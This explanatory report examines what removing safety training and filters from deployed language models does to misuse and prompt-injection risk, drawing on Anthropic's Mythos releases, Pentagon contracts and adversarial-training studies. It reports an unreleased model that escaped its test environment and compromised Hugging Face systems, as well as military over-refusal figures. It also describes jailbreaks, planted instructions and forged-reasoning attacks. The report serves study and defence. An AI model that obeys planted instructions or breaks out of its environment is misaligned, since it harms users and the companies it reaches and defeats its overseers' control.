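# What happens to a deployed AI model's security when its safety training and output filters are removed

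## What do safety fine-tuning and output filters protect against?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer these models as chatbots and, increasingly, as agents that act through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Before release, developers use safety fine-tuning, a round of training after the main one, to teach the model to refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably. They also add output filters, which are separate programs that check the model's answers and block or reroute some of them.

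Most people use models with these protections in place, but some trusted customers, including militaries and security firms, receive a privileged deployment, a version with fewer safeguards than the public one. Trust in the customer addresses the risk that they will do harm with the model, but not the risk that someone else will take control of it while the customer is using it. Safety training and filters affect both risks, though unevenly, so the added risk from removing them depends on which of the two is being considered.

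### How developers build a deployed model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of stages that begins with pretraining, once the data are ready. Over weeks or months, the model processes a huge amount of text on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may continue with more questions.

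Instruction training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on requests paired with good answers, then usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer.

Safety fine-tuning uses the same method. Its examples include requests for help with weapons or fraud, and the model is rewarded for refusing them. This makes some answers more likely and others less likely, rather than giving the model a fixed rule. The effect can weaken in situations unlike those the training covered. Bengio and colleagues, for example, point to research in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are rare in their training data. Refusal training also leaves most of the underlying knowledge in the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in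 Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, which is one argument for keeping dangerous material out of the pretraining data.

Adversarial training happens next or at the same time. Developers construct attacks that make the model misbehave, then train it to handle them properly. This requires specific examples of failure, so it tends to lag behind attackers, who keep finding new ones. In one crowd-sourced effort that Bengio and colleagues cite, participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

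Once the model is finished, the developer builds other software around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around models such as GPT-5. That software may include an input filter, which checks what the model receives, and an output filter, which checks what it produces. Many filters are AI models trained to classify text as permitted or forbidden. Anthropic, for instance, trains the filters for its Claude Fable 5 model to distinguish four kinds of cybersecurity request, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. The company includes a "safety margin" that blocks some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

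Developers combine these layers because none of them is enough on its own. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a study of attack detectors, finds a consistent view in the recent literature that training alone cannot secure a model and that the major laboratories now spread their safeguards across user inputs, tool use and final outputs. A filter runs outside the model and can be switched off without changing the weights, whereas removing refusals means altering the weights themselves.

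### Two dangers, one agent

An analyst at a government agency might work with an AI agent that reads and summarizes foreign documents and can send email from the analyst's account.

Suppose first that the analyst asks the agent to write working ransomware. A model with safety training will normally refuse. The analyst then rephrases the request, or breaks it into smaller tasks that each look harmless, until the model complies. This is called a jailbreak, which is user input that gets the model to do what it was trained to refuse, and the danger is misuse by an authorised person.

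Now suppose the analyst is honest and asks the agent to summarize a forty-page report. The report's author has included an instruction, in text too faint for a human to notice, to forward the analyst's recent files to an outside address. If the agent follows it, the files leak, and the analyst may never learn why. In this attack, called prompt injection, an outsider manipulates the model by planting instructions in material it reads.

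Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", objected in a blog post that people keep using it to mean jailbreaking. By his definition, prompt injection requires trusted and untrusted text to be joined in a single input, so an attack that doesn't combine them may be a jailbreak but isn't prompt injection.

Joining them is dangerous because a language model has no internal division between instructions and data. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with SQL injection, an old database weakness in which an attacker types a command into a web form that expects a name or an address, and the database runs it. Programmers can fix the underlying flaw because databases treat commands and data differently and can be made to read an entry only as data. A language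 model receives the developer's instructions, the analyst's request and the foreign report as one run of text, from which it predicts the next fragment. David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises designers to assume that an attacker can directly use every tool the agent can reach.

The term "prompt injection" is still used loosely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, apply it to any input designed to get around a model's safeguards, including jailbreaks. A success rate reported for prompt injection may therefore cover attacks by dishonest users, attacks through poisoned documents, or both.

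### Which protection meets which danger

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse requests mainly because of their content. This suits a request for ransomware, which is objectionable whoever makes it. But the planted instruction to forward files is objectionable only because of where it came from, since the analyst may ask the agent to do the same thing several times a day. A model could therefore refuse every forbidden request and still send the files.

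| Protection | Misuse by the authorised user | Manipulation by an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning (refusals) | Main defence inside the model | Helps only if the planted instruction asks for something forbidden in itself |
| Adversarial training | Helps if the training included jailbreaks | Helps if the training included prompt injections |
| Training to rank instructions by source | Helps keep the user from overriding the developer's rules | Main defence inside the model |
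| Input filter | Screens the user's request | Helps only if it also reads documents and tool results |
| Output filter | Blocks forbidden answers | Weak against an action that looks ordinary, such as an email |
| Vetting of users | Strong | None |
| Limited permissions, human approval | Limits some harmful actions | Limits what a hijacked agent can do |

The entry on ranking refers to the Instruction Hierarchy, a method that Wallace and colleagues published in 2024. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a study of attacks on agents connected to online business software, describes the method as training a model to prioritize the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), then the user, then text that a tool returns. In the analyst's case, the order to forward the files is inside a document, so it has the lowest rank and higher-ranked instructions should override it. But the ranking is still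 a learned tendency, and David C's objection applies to it: training imposes a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not contain one.

Filters can also miss malicious instructions in the material that tools bring back. *AgentRedBench* points out that four well-known guard models (filters built from language models), including Llama Guard and WildGuard, were trained on chat-style data and not on this material. Such a filter may detect a user's question about explosives but miss a line of instructions in the middle of a customs report. Some newer filters do monitor tools, so the weakness comes from how developers have trained filters and where they have placed them, and is not inherent to filters.

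Misuse and manipulation can overlap. A planted instruction can ask for something forbidden in itself, such as writing malicious code and mailing it to the analyst's colleagues. The attacker then has to get past the model's refusals too, even though the analyst is innocent. This is the most direct way that removing refusals could make manipulation easier as well as misuse.

Vetting is the clearest example of why the dangers need separate safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards into four kinds: limiting what a model is capable of, training it to refuse, controlling it from outside with filters and monitors, and restricting who has access. A developer relies on the last kind when it gives a trusted customer a less restricted model. It can check each user's identity and employer, record their requests and cut off access after abuse. These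 checks can fail, because an employee may turn malicious or a thief may steal a password, but they act on the person who could do the harm.

Background checks on analysts don't protect against whoever wrote the foreign report. That person never applied for an account, and David C defines the attacker in this kind of injection as someone with no direct access to the system. The checks may even increase the potential damage, because an organisation that trusts its analysts is likely to give their agents access to more valuable files and wider permissions.

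### Measuring attacks

Researchers measure both dangers by attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their goal. For misuse, success usually means the model gives a forbidden answer, while for manipulation it means the agent carries out the planted instruction. A low rate for one danger is not evidence of a low rate for the other.

The number of attempts matters just as much. The rate for one attempt is the chance that a single try works. The rate for k attempts is the chance that at least one try out of k works, which is closer to what a persistent attacker cares about. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

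1 − (1 − p)^k

If a hypothetical agent falls for 2% of planted instructions, an attacker who plants ten poisoned documents has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who plants a hundred has about an 87% chance. If better training halves that rate to 1%, the chance with a hundred documents falls only to about 63%. The attacker needs 35 documents for a better-than-even chance against the weaker agent and 69 against the stronger one. Halving the rate therefore roughly doubles the attacker's work, which helps when each attempt takes a lot of money or effort or is likely to draw attention, but helps much less when the attacker can post hundreds of documents.

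The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true in practice. Suppose each attempt succeeds 4% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half, so that the average is still 2%. A hundred attempts on a randomly chosen task would then succeed at least once about 49% of the time, far below the 87% that the formula gives. Measured success rates also rise more slowly than the formula predicts. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, in one setting without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the two-hundredth, for which the formula gives almost exactly 100%.

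A success rate measured with a fixed list of attacks can also understate the danger. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises each attempt based on how the defence responded to the last, so the chance of success can rise from one try to the next. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts and whether the attacker could learn between them.

### What "removal" means

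People speak of a model with its safeguards removed as if this were a single condition. It is better to think of a scale.

The mildest change is to the terms of use. The developer lets a customer do things that its public rules prohibit but leaves the weights and filters unchanged. The model may still refuse work that the contract now allows.

The developer can go further and lift some of the filters. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Lifting a filter does not change what the model learned in training, including any resistance to planted instructions. Whether it makes the model easier to manipulate depends on which filter the developer lifts. If the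 developer removes the filter that screens incoming documents for hidden instructions along with the one that blocks answers about malware, the analyst's agent loses a protection unrelated to the analyst's own requests.

A deeper way to reduce refusals is to train the model further, which changes its weights. The developer can train it to accept some kinds of request that it used to refuse, perhaps only within one field. The most extreme case is the helpful-only model, which is trained to comply with every request, however harmful.

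Only the developer can freely change or remove a closed model's safeguards, but anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and do the same. Casper and colleagues write that external filters are trivial to disable for anyone who has the model, and that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. Thousands of open-weight text models whose safeguards were deliberately trained away are already in circulation. Some models lose their safeguards by accident, because training for a harmless purpose can also weaken refusals.

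The two dangers become harder to separate when the change is to the model's weights rather than its filters. Training produces both a model's refusals and its resistance to planted instructions. Both are stored in the same weights, and training aimed at one behaviour can disturb another. Bengio and colleagues describe models that were trained to write insecure code and then began to give malicious advice on unrelated topics. Similarly, an agency that asks for a model that refuses its analysts less often may also get one that is less resistant to instructions planted in the documents it reads.

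## Who uses models with these protections removed, and why?

Security firms, biologists, military staff and the developers' own testers use models with fewer protections than the public versions, but the protections removed vary from case to case. Anthropic's arrangement for Claude Mythos is the easiest to describe because the company has published which filters it lifts and for whom. The military cases are harder to describe because much of the paperwork is secret and the US government has given conflicting accounts of what it contains.

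### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of security teams and providers of critical software through Project Glasswing. It withheld the model from everyone else until it had filters it considered strong enough to prevent misuse. In June it released the next version in two forms. Anthropic said at the launch that the public version, Fable 5, had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on another model's answers. When a request triggers one of these filters, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 was the same model without the cybersecurity filters, and only the Glasswing partners could use it.

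Anthropic planned a third configuration for biologists, with the biology and chemistry filters lifted and the cybersecurity filters still on. Each customer would have only the filters that obstruct its work removed. The model's weights stayed the same, and so did its trained refusals. As an added protection, Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic on both products so that it could look for new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests.

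The arrangement was interrupted within weeks, when a jailbreak prompted the US government to impose export controls and Anthropic suspended access to both models. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on July 1 that they had returned, and that a new filter in Fable 5 blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". The government gained a say in who counts as a trusted customer, because Mythos 5 came back only for a set of US organisations that the government had approved, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

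Anthropic has since narrowed the filters on the public version. Fable 5.1, released in September, can search for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. *Made with Fable 5.1* lists the work that still goes to an Opus model, including penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) and scanning compiled programs. Anthropic expected the cybersecurity filters to intervene about 60% less often per session for users of its coding tool. Developers had complained about the filters, and the founder of a company that routes requests between models told the news site Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly for this reason (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*).

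The 5.2 release of November 2026 keeps the same structure, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the release's technical report. Benchmark scores suggest how much the filters reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks on which the filters intervened. Outside the filtered subjects, a vetted customer gains very little from access to Mythos.

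Mythos still refuses some requests. In tests before the September release, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as its other recent models. It was also the company's most robust model so far on an external test of prompt injection. Both results would be expected if Anthropic had changed only the filters.

### Vetted security teams

Mythos is part of a wider system that gives security professionals models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers them "reduced blocking classifiers", meaning filters that block less. The programme used to cover Opus and Sonnet models at a single level of access. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers and has also covered Mythos models.

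Most programmers don't need this access. According to Anthropic, the public models will review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts. A team may need to apply if Claude blocks it from confirming that an exploit works or from running an authorised penetration test. Cycode, a security vendor in the programme, wanted access to check whether a flaw is exploitable in a particular application, which requires working out how an attacker would reach it. Cycode writes that Anthropic reviews each organisation before lifting the blocks on dual-use work, which could serve either attack or defence, but keeps prohibited uses blocked for everyone.

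Monitoring is less settled. An earlier version of the programme required customers to let Anthropic retain their data. For Mythos 5.2, eligible customers that already have an agreement under which Anthropic stores nothing can keep that agreement for now. Anthropic plans to replace such agreements with automated monitoring of records held on the customer's own infrastructure. Until then, it has no stored records from some organisations with reduced filters, so it can't check them for misuse afterwards. Those records might be the only trace of what happened if an employee turns malicious or an outsider hijacks the organisation's agent.

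OpenAI also has a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic's comparison table lists it at 61% on a cybersecurity benchmark, against 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, although each laboratory's score comes from different tasks. The score alone is not enough to tell whether OpenAI retrained the model, lifted filters or did both, so GPT-6 Cyber can't be counted alongside Mythos as a case of filter removal.

### Tests inside the laboratories

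Developers also remove safeguards for their own staff, because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. When Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests on Fable 5 with its filters set to block, the model made no progress. Yet Anthropic says the same model without those filters, sold as Mythos 5, had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world. To measure the model's abilities rather than its filters, Anthropic ran the equivalent tests on Mythos 5.1 with the cybersecurity safeguards off.

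With its filters switched off, a model still refuses some requests because of its training, and these refusals can distort a test in the same way. If a model declines to plan a dangerous experiment, the tester can't tell whether it could have planned one. Helpful-only models, which refuse nothing, solve this problem. They let a laboratory estimate what an attacker could get from the model after stealing its weights or finding a reliable jailbreak. How safe they are depends on who can access them and how well the laboratory isolates them.

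Models tested without guardrails can escape their test environments. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model did so in July 2026 and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had deliberately removed the model's guardrails for the exercise, according to Talos, which does not specify whether that meant filters, refusals or both. Talos calls the episode an unintended breakout, not an external hack. Other reports support parts of this account. Axios wrote that OpenAI paused some work on models after the Hugging Face incident. The Intercept's article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* mentioned disclosures by both OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing.

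### The Pentagon's contracts

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million and covered prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork, much of it redacted.

One of these documents, an updated version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003, lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things that OpenAI would test and refine for the military. It defines them as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", as The Intercept reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted P00003 that day. The paperwork does not describe the kinds of request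 that the models should stop refusing.

OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that they agreed to this. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The Intercept that the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the final contract did not contain it. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

The government's lawyer gave a different account at first. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received were marked as drafts. When The Intercept asked whether the document with the refusal clause was final, the Justice Department attorney representing the Pentagon said it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the attorney withdrew that statement and said the department needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon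 official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested that the document might be a draft. He promised to explain how it had passed the department's checks, but stopped answering questions. Days later, the attorney said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

OpenAI signed a further version on February 27, which allows the military to use its models on classified networks. It has the same heading about refining Mission Models, but the government redacted all the text beneath it. The public record therefore supports the claim that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses, but without the redacted text, we can't tell whether OpenAI agreed to build one.

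The next day OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026), in which it said it was not providing "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It said it would run the models in its own cloud, keep full control of its safeguards, update its filters as needed, and involve staff with security clearances. It listed mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions as prohibited uses. The contract itself permits "all lawful purposes", and its clause on autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

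OpenAI's statement and the disputed clause don't necessarily contradict each other. A developer could train a model to answer many more military questions but still refuse to help with, say, a biological weapon. Even with that safety training and filters in place, the model might very rarely refuse the Pentagon's requests. Evans's denial concerns the contract's wording, and the February statement rules out models with no safety training, but neither gives a refusal rate. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, read the clause more severely and told The Intercept that it probably meant "little or no safeguards".

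OpenAI also alleged that other laboratories, which it did not name, had "reduced or removed" their guardrails in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. Earlier that month, the news site Semafor reported something similar about Google and xAI in connection with GenAI.mil, a Pentagon programme that offers chatbots to military staff. Both companies had accepted the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" and removed some model-level restrictions, according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). OpenAI accepted the same demand but supplied the ordinary ChatGPT with its standard guardrails. The article relies on unnamed sources, and the companies did not immediately respond to its questions. "Model-level restrictions" might mean trained refusals or rules in the developer's standing instructions, and removing one is quite different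 from removing the other.

Google later signed a separate agreement for classified work. Fudan University cites a Reuters report, based on The Information, that the deal allows use for "any lawful government purpose". The deal includes language against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human supervision, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. These terms limit how the government may use Google's models, so we can't tell from them whether the filters or training were changed.

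When Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models for national security customers in June 2025, it said they refuse less often when handling classified material. Either retraining or lighter filters could produce that behaviour. Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon was about contract terms. The Intercept reports that the company would not extend its deal to classified networks unless the contract prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but a federal judge later overturned the designation.

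### The case for removal

Security companies argue that safeguards meant for the public hinder defenders, a problem Cisco Talos calls a "safety penalty". A model may refuse an analyst's request to untangle the disguised code in a piece of malware, or to explain an exploit that attackers are already using, because the request resembles an attack. The analyst then has to do the work by hand during an emergency, while attackers can choose an open-weight model with fewer restrictions. Talos cites a break-in at Hugging Face, where the company's usual cloud model refused to help investigate. Switching to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, delayed the response.

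Talos wants to keep safeguards but let the organisation that uses the model control them. It suggests several ways to do this, from hosting a model privately to sharing one across an industry. One proposal is a gateway that detects when the main model refuses a request and sends it to a smaller, unrestricted model.

Talos is a vendor stating a position, and it gives no figures for how often refusals obstruct real investigations. The incident also supports the opposite case, since by Talos's account the break-in began with a model whose guardrails OpenAI had removed. Talos's argument deals almost entirely with the authorised user, but analysts who investigate malware and intrusions have to give their models material written by attackers, which can contain planted instructions. A gateway that forwards whatever the main model refuses could send some of the most hostile material to the least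 protected model. Talos acknowledges that guardrails can help keep agents in check.

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), researchers at the military contractor EdgeRunner AI, make a similar argument in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. They say that soldiers must understand violence and terrorism to do their jobs, and that a model must not refuse their legitimate questions. They tested 31 public models on 221 such questions written by US Army veterans. DeepSeek R1 answered the most, at 66.7%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 46.6%, GPT 5.2 4.2%, and GPT 5 Nano 1.5%.

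The veterans chose questions that were realistic and common but also likely to trigger refusals, so the test shows how models handle hard cases. It does not show that a soldier using GPT 5.2 would be refused 95% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank for 12.8% of the questions. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute these blanks to filters around the model, which they expect a military deployment could remove fairly easily. Refusals in the weights are harder to remove. EdgeRunner's own model, which the company had already trained for military work, still refused 96.7% of the questions, almost the same share as the public model the company built it from.

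The researchers then applied refusal ablation, which edits a model's internals to suppress refusals. The share of questions answered rose from 3% to 69.5%, while performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. Raising the share to about 93% reduced performance by 14%. FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that the military should have models built without this kind of refusal training from the start, though they would keep other safety behaviours that do not impede a mission. They tested military knowledge, science, mathematics and following instructions, but not whether the edited model is easier to hijack, so the effect on security remains unknown.

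The Pentagon asks for "all lawful uses" on the grounds that the law decides what a military may do, and a supplier has no standing to add further limits. Albergotti argues similarly in his own commentary that people in the military will probably decide how to use the technology because they will answer for the results. Some critics of military AI partly agree. Khlaaf is worried that private companies are making decisions about targeting and guardrails that are properly obligations of the state. Dorsey and a co-author (2026) object to the companies' prohibitions for another reason. In the legal commentary *Testing the Limits*, they argue that the focus on fully autonomous weapons draws attention away from the tools that already help people select and prioritise targets.

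According to Albergotti, Anthropic replied in part that the military might endanger lives by using a model in situations where it does not work well enough. Legal authority to use a model does not make it reliable, nor does it stop an enemy from manipulating the model by planting instructions in an intercepted document.

### Military targeting with unmodified models

Many ordinary models will identify military targets, although the case for removing protections assumes that they refuse military work. The evaluation company Vals AI tested commercial models on this task and published the results in November 2026 as *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*. It tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

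The company built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, journalists and ambulances, and asked models to mark targets in drone images. In a longer exercise, models reported whether people were visible below a drone. Each report of people led to a simulated strike, and the model then saw the aftermath. A third exercise used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex. A US strike hit that school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, mostly children.

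*You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that models often marked civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or wounded soldiers as targets, and many marked a school. Most continued after seeing casualties. No filter blocked a request, so every refusal came from the model itself. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 selected at least one target 71% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-6 Astra. Describing the task as a video game raised Astra's rate to 92% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 36% to 82%.

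Vals AI tested the models' willingness to help, mostly in artificial scenarios. It did not ask them to decide on a strike, which they typically refuse to do, or measure how accurately they identified targets, whether they complied with the law of armed conflict, or how they would perform in real US military work. The results still complicate the debate over removing protections. Fable's special filters cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, so there may be no filter to remove for conventional targeting. And if one false sentence can raise a model's willingness from 6% to 92%, its refusals were already a weak barrier to misuse. The unmodified model is still unsatisfactory for an army, which can hardly build a dependable system that relies on giving its own software false information.

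The video-game trick is a jailbreak because the person giving the task supplies the false description. But the researchers could also get models to continue by altering the images without changing the instructions. In a real deployment, the enemy controls some of what the camera sees. Vals AI did not test whether an enemy could exploit this, for example to steer a model away from a real target or towards a false one.

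## How does adversarial training make a model harder to manipulate?

Adversarial training teaches a model to continue its user's task when the material it reads contains instructions from someone else. This training is the model's main built-in protection against prompt injection, and it remains when the filters are removed. On some tests, well under 1% of single attempts now succeed against the best models. But nobody has shown that training can stop every attack, and it can make a model worse at handling harmless text.

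### The training cycle

A developer that wants to protect the analyst's agent might start with ordinary tasks, such as foreign reports paired with accurate summaries. The developer plants instructions in the reports and runs the model to see which ones it follows. It keeps the attacks that work, then trains the model to respond to each poisoned report with the accurate summary of the original. The retrained model resists those attacks, so the developer searches for new ones that still work and trains again.

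Researchers write this goal as a min-max problem, a form that Madry and colleagues made standard in 2017 for programs that classify images:

min_θ E_(x, y) [ max_(δ ∈ Δ) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a task and its material, and y is the correct result. The attacker adds text δ to the material, chosen from Δ, the set of everything the attacker can add. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y. The inner maximum is the greatest loss that any addition from Δ can cause on a given task. E is the average of these worst-case losses over all tasks, and the outer minimum means adjusting the weights to make that average as small as possible.

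For images, Δ is usually the set of changes too small for a person to notice, and an algorithm can get close to the worst one by calculating how the loss changes with each pixel. Text is harder, because nobody can search every document an attacker might write. Developers therefore use the best attacks they have found in place of the true maximum, and an outsider may find a stronger attack.

If the target output y is the finished summary, the model learns to finish the task despite the interference. If y is a refusal, the model learns to stop when a document looks suspicious, so an attacker who only wants to stop the work can do so by making a document look suspicious.

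### How developers build the examples

The Instruction Hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source, needs two kinds of training example. When the lower-ranked text was compatible with the higher-ranked instructions, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to follow both. When the two conflicted, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranked text were absent. OpenAI still tests its models on this ranking. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, gives a 99.99% success rate at resisting users' attempts to override higher-ranked instructions.

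StruQ, an academic method from 2024, puts the instruction and the data in separate fields with reserved markers between them. It then trains a model on examples with instructions planted in the data field, to teach the model to follow only the instruction in the other field. SecAlign, a later method from much of the same team, uses preference training. Each example with a planted instruction comes with two answers, a correct one to the user's request and an incorrect one to the planted instruction. Training makes the correct answer more likely relative to the incorrect one.

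SecAlign makes models much more resistant to simple attacks. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The model avoided carrying out the planted instructions in 99.3% of cases with SecAlign, up from 50.9% without it.

A fixed set of attacks goes out of date as models learn to resist it, so the large laboratories have automated the search for new ones. In 2025 Google DeepMind described a system that continually attacks its Gemini models with planted instructions, many of them meant to extract private information. Google then fine-tuned Gemini to ignore the attacks that worked and complete the user's request.

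OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker is a language model that is rewarded when the agent obeys a planted instruction. Before finalizing an attack, it can test a draft on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft. In one attack that OpenAI published in December 2025, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks the attacker found. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also admitted that month that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

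The company uses its current attacker, GPT-Red, to generate attacks for training its main models. An automated attacker like this can make far more attempts than a human team and has access to reasoning that the developer hides from outsiders. But it may keep using a few kinds of attack that earn it rewards, in which case the target mostly learns to resist those.

### Role confusion

A model could resist a planted instruction because it detects that the instruction came from a web page and so has no authority, or because it recognises a request for passwords as a typical attack. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, call the first role perception and the second attack memorization. Only role perception should work against new kinds of attack, but Ye and colleagues argue that current models depend mainly on memorization.

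The software around a model labels each piece of text to show whether it came from the developer, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning. To test whether these labels determine how the model represents the text, Ye and colleagues presented neutral web passages under each of five labels. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. The wording was the same under every label, so the classifier could learn only how the label affected that activity.

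In a test on a short conversation about gardening, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, the style of the model's reasoning affected the classifier's output more than its label did. With the original labels, the classifier gave an average probability of 85% that the reasoning was reasoning. With all the labels removed, the figure was 83%. With the whole conversation labelled as the user's words, it was 85% again, and the classifier gave only a 2% probability that the reasoning came from the user.

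Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" for when a model gives text the authority of a trusted source because it sounds like that source. They tested this by giving models forged reasoning written in the target model's own style. In one experiment, an agent had to summarize a web page that contained a planted order to upload a file of secrets. The order alone worked on most models in 0–2% of attempts, but adding forged reasoning raised the rate to 56–70%.

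The content of the forged argument hardly mattered. In the chat version of the test, in which models received harmful requests, absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. But when another model rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument and remove the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that style causes the failure.

The account also fits ordinary injections. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data and sorted them by how much confusion the internal measurement showed. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the least confused group and 70% in the most confused. This is only a correlation, and the models in the attack experiments, which included GPT-5 and o4-mini, are older than those now in use. Newer models resist far more attacks, but we can't tell from a lower success rate alone whether they have become better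 at tracking who wrote a passage or have just learned to recognise more attacks.

If labels at the edges of a passage are too weak, a developer can try marking every fragment of text inside it. Two academic methods, ISE and ASIDE, do this by changing the numerical form in which the model receives each fragment, depending on whether it is instruction or data. Hermon and colleagues found that, in Llama 3.1 8B, the share of planted instructions that the model did not carry out rose from 50.9% to 86.0% with ISE and 94.3% with ASIDE. Both fall short of SecAlign's 99.3%, so marking each fragment has not yet made training on attacks unnecessary.

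### The 2026 competition

Much of the evidence on how far training has worked comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with support from several AI developers and government institutes in the UK and US. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for a share of $40,000 and made 271,588 distinct attempts to hijack 13 models.

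The organisers built 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as email or shopping software, in 15 it worked on computer code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots. Each scenario gave the agent an innocent task and let the participant write part of the material the agent would read. The participant had to get the agent to take a specified harmful action without revealing the attack in its final reply. In one scenario, for example, a user asks for any urgent emails, and planted text in a marketing message tells the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios a program checked the action and a language model graded the reply. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

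Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5%. Attacks worked most often on agents that used tools (4.8%) and least often on coding agents (2.5%). Despite the low rates, participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady pace, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

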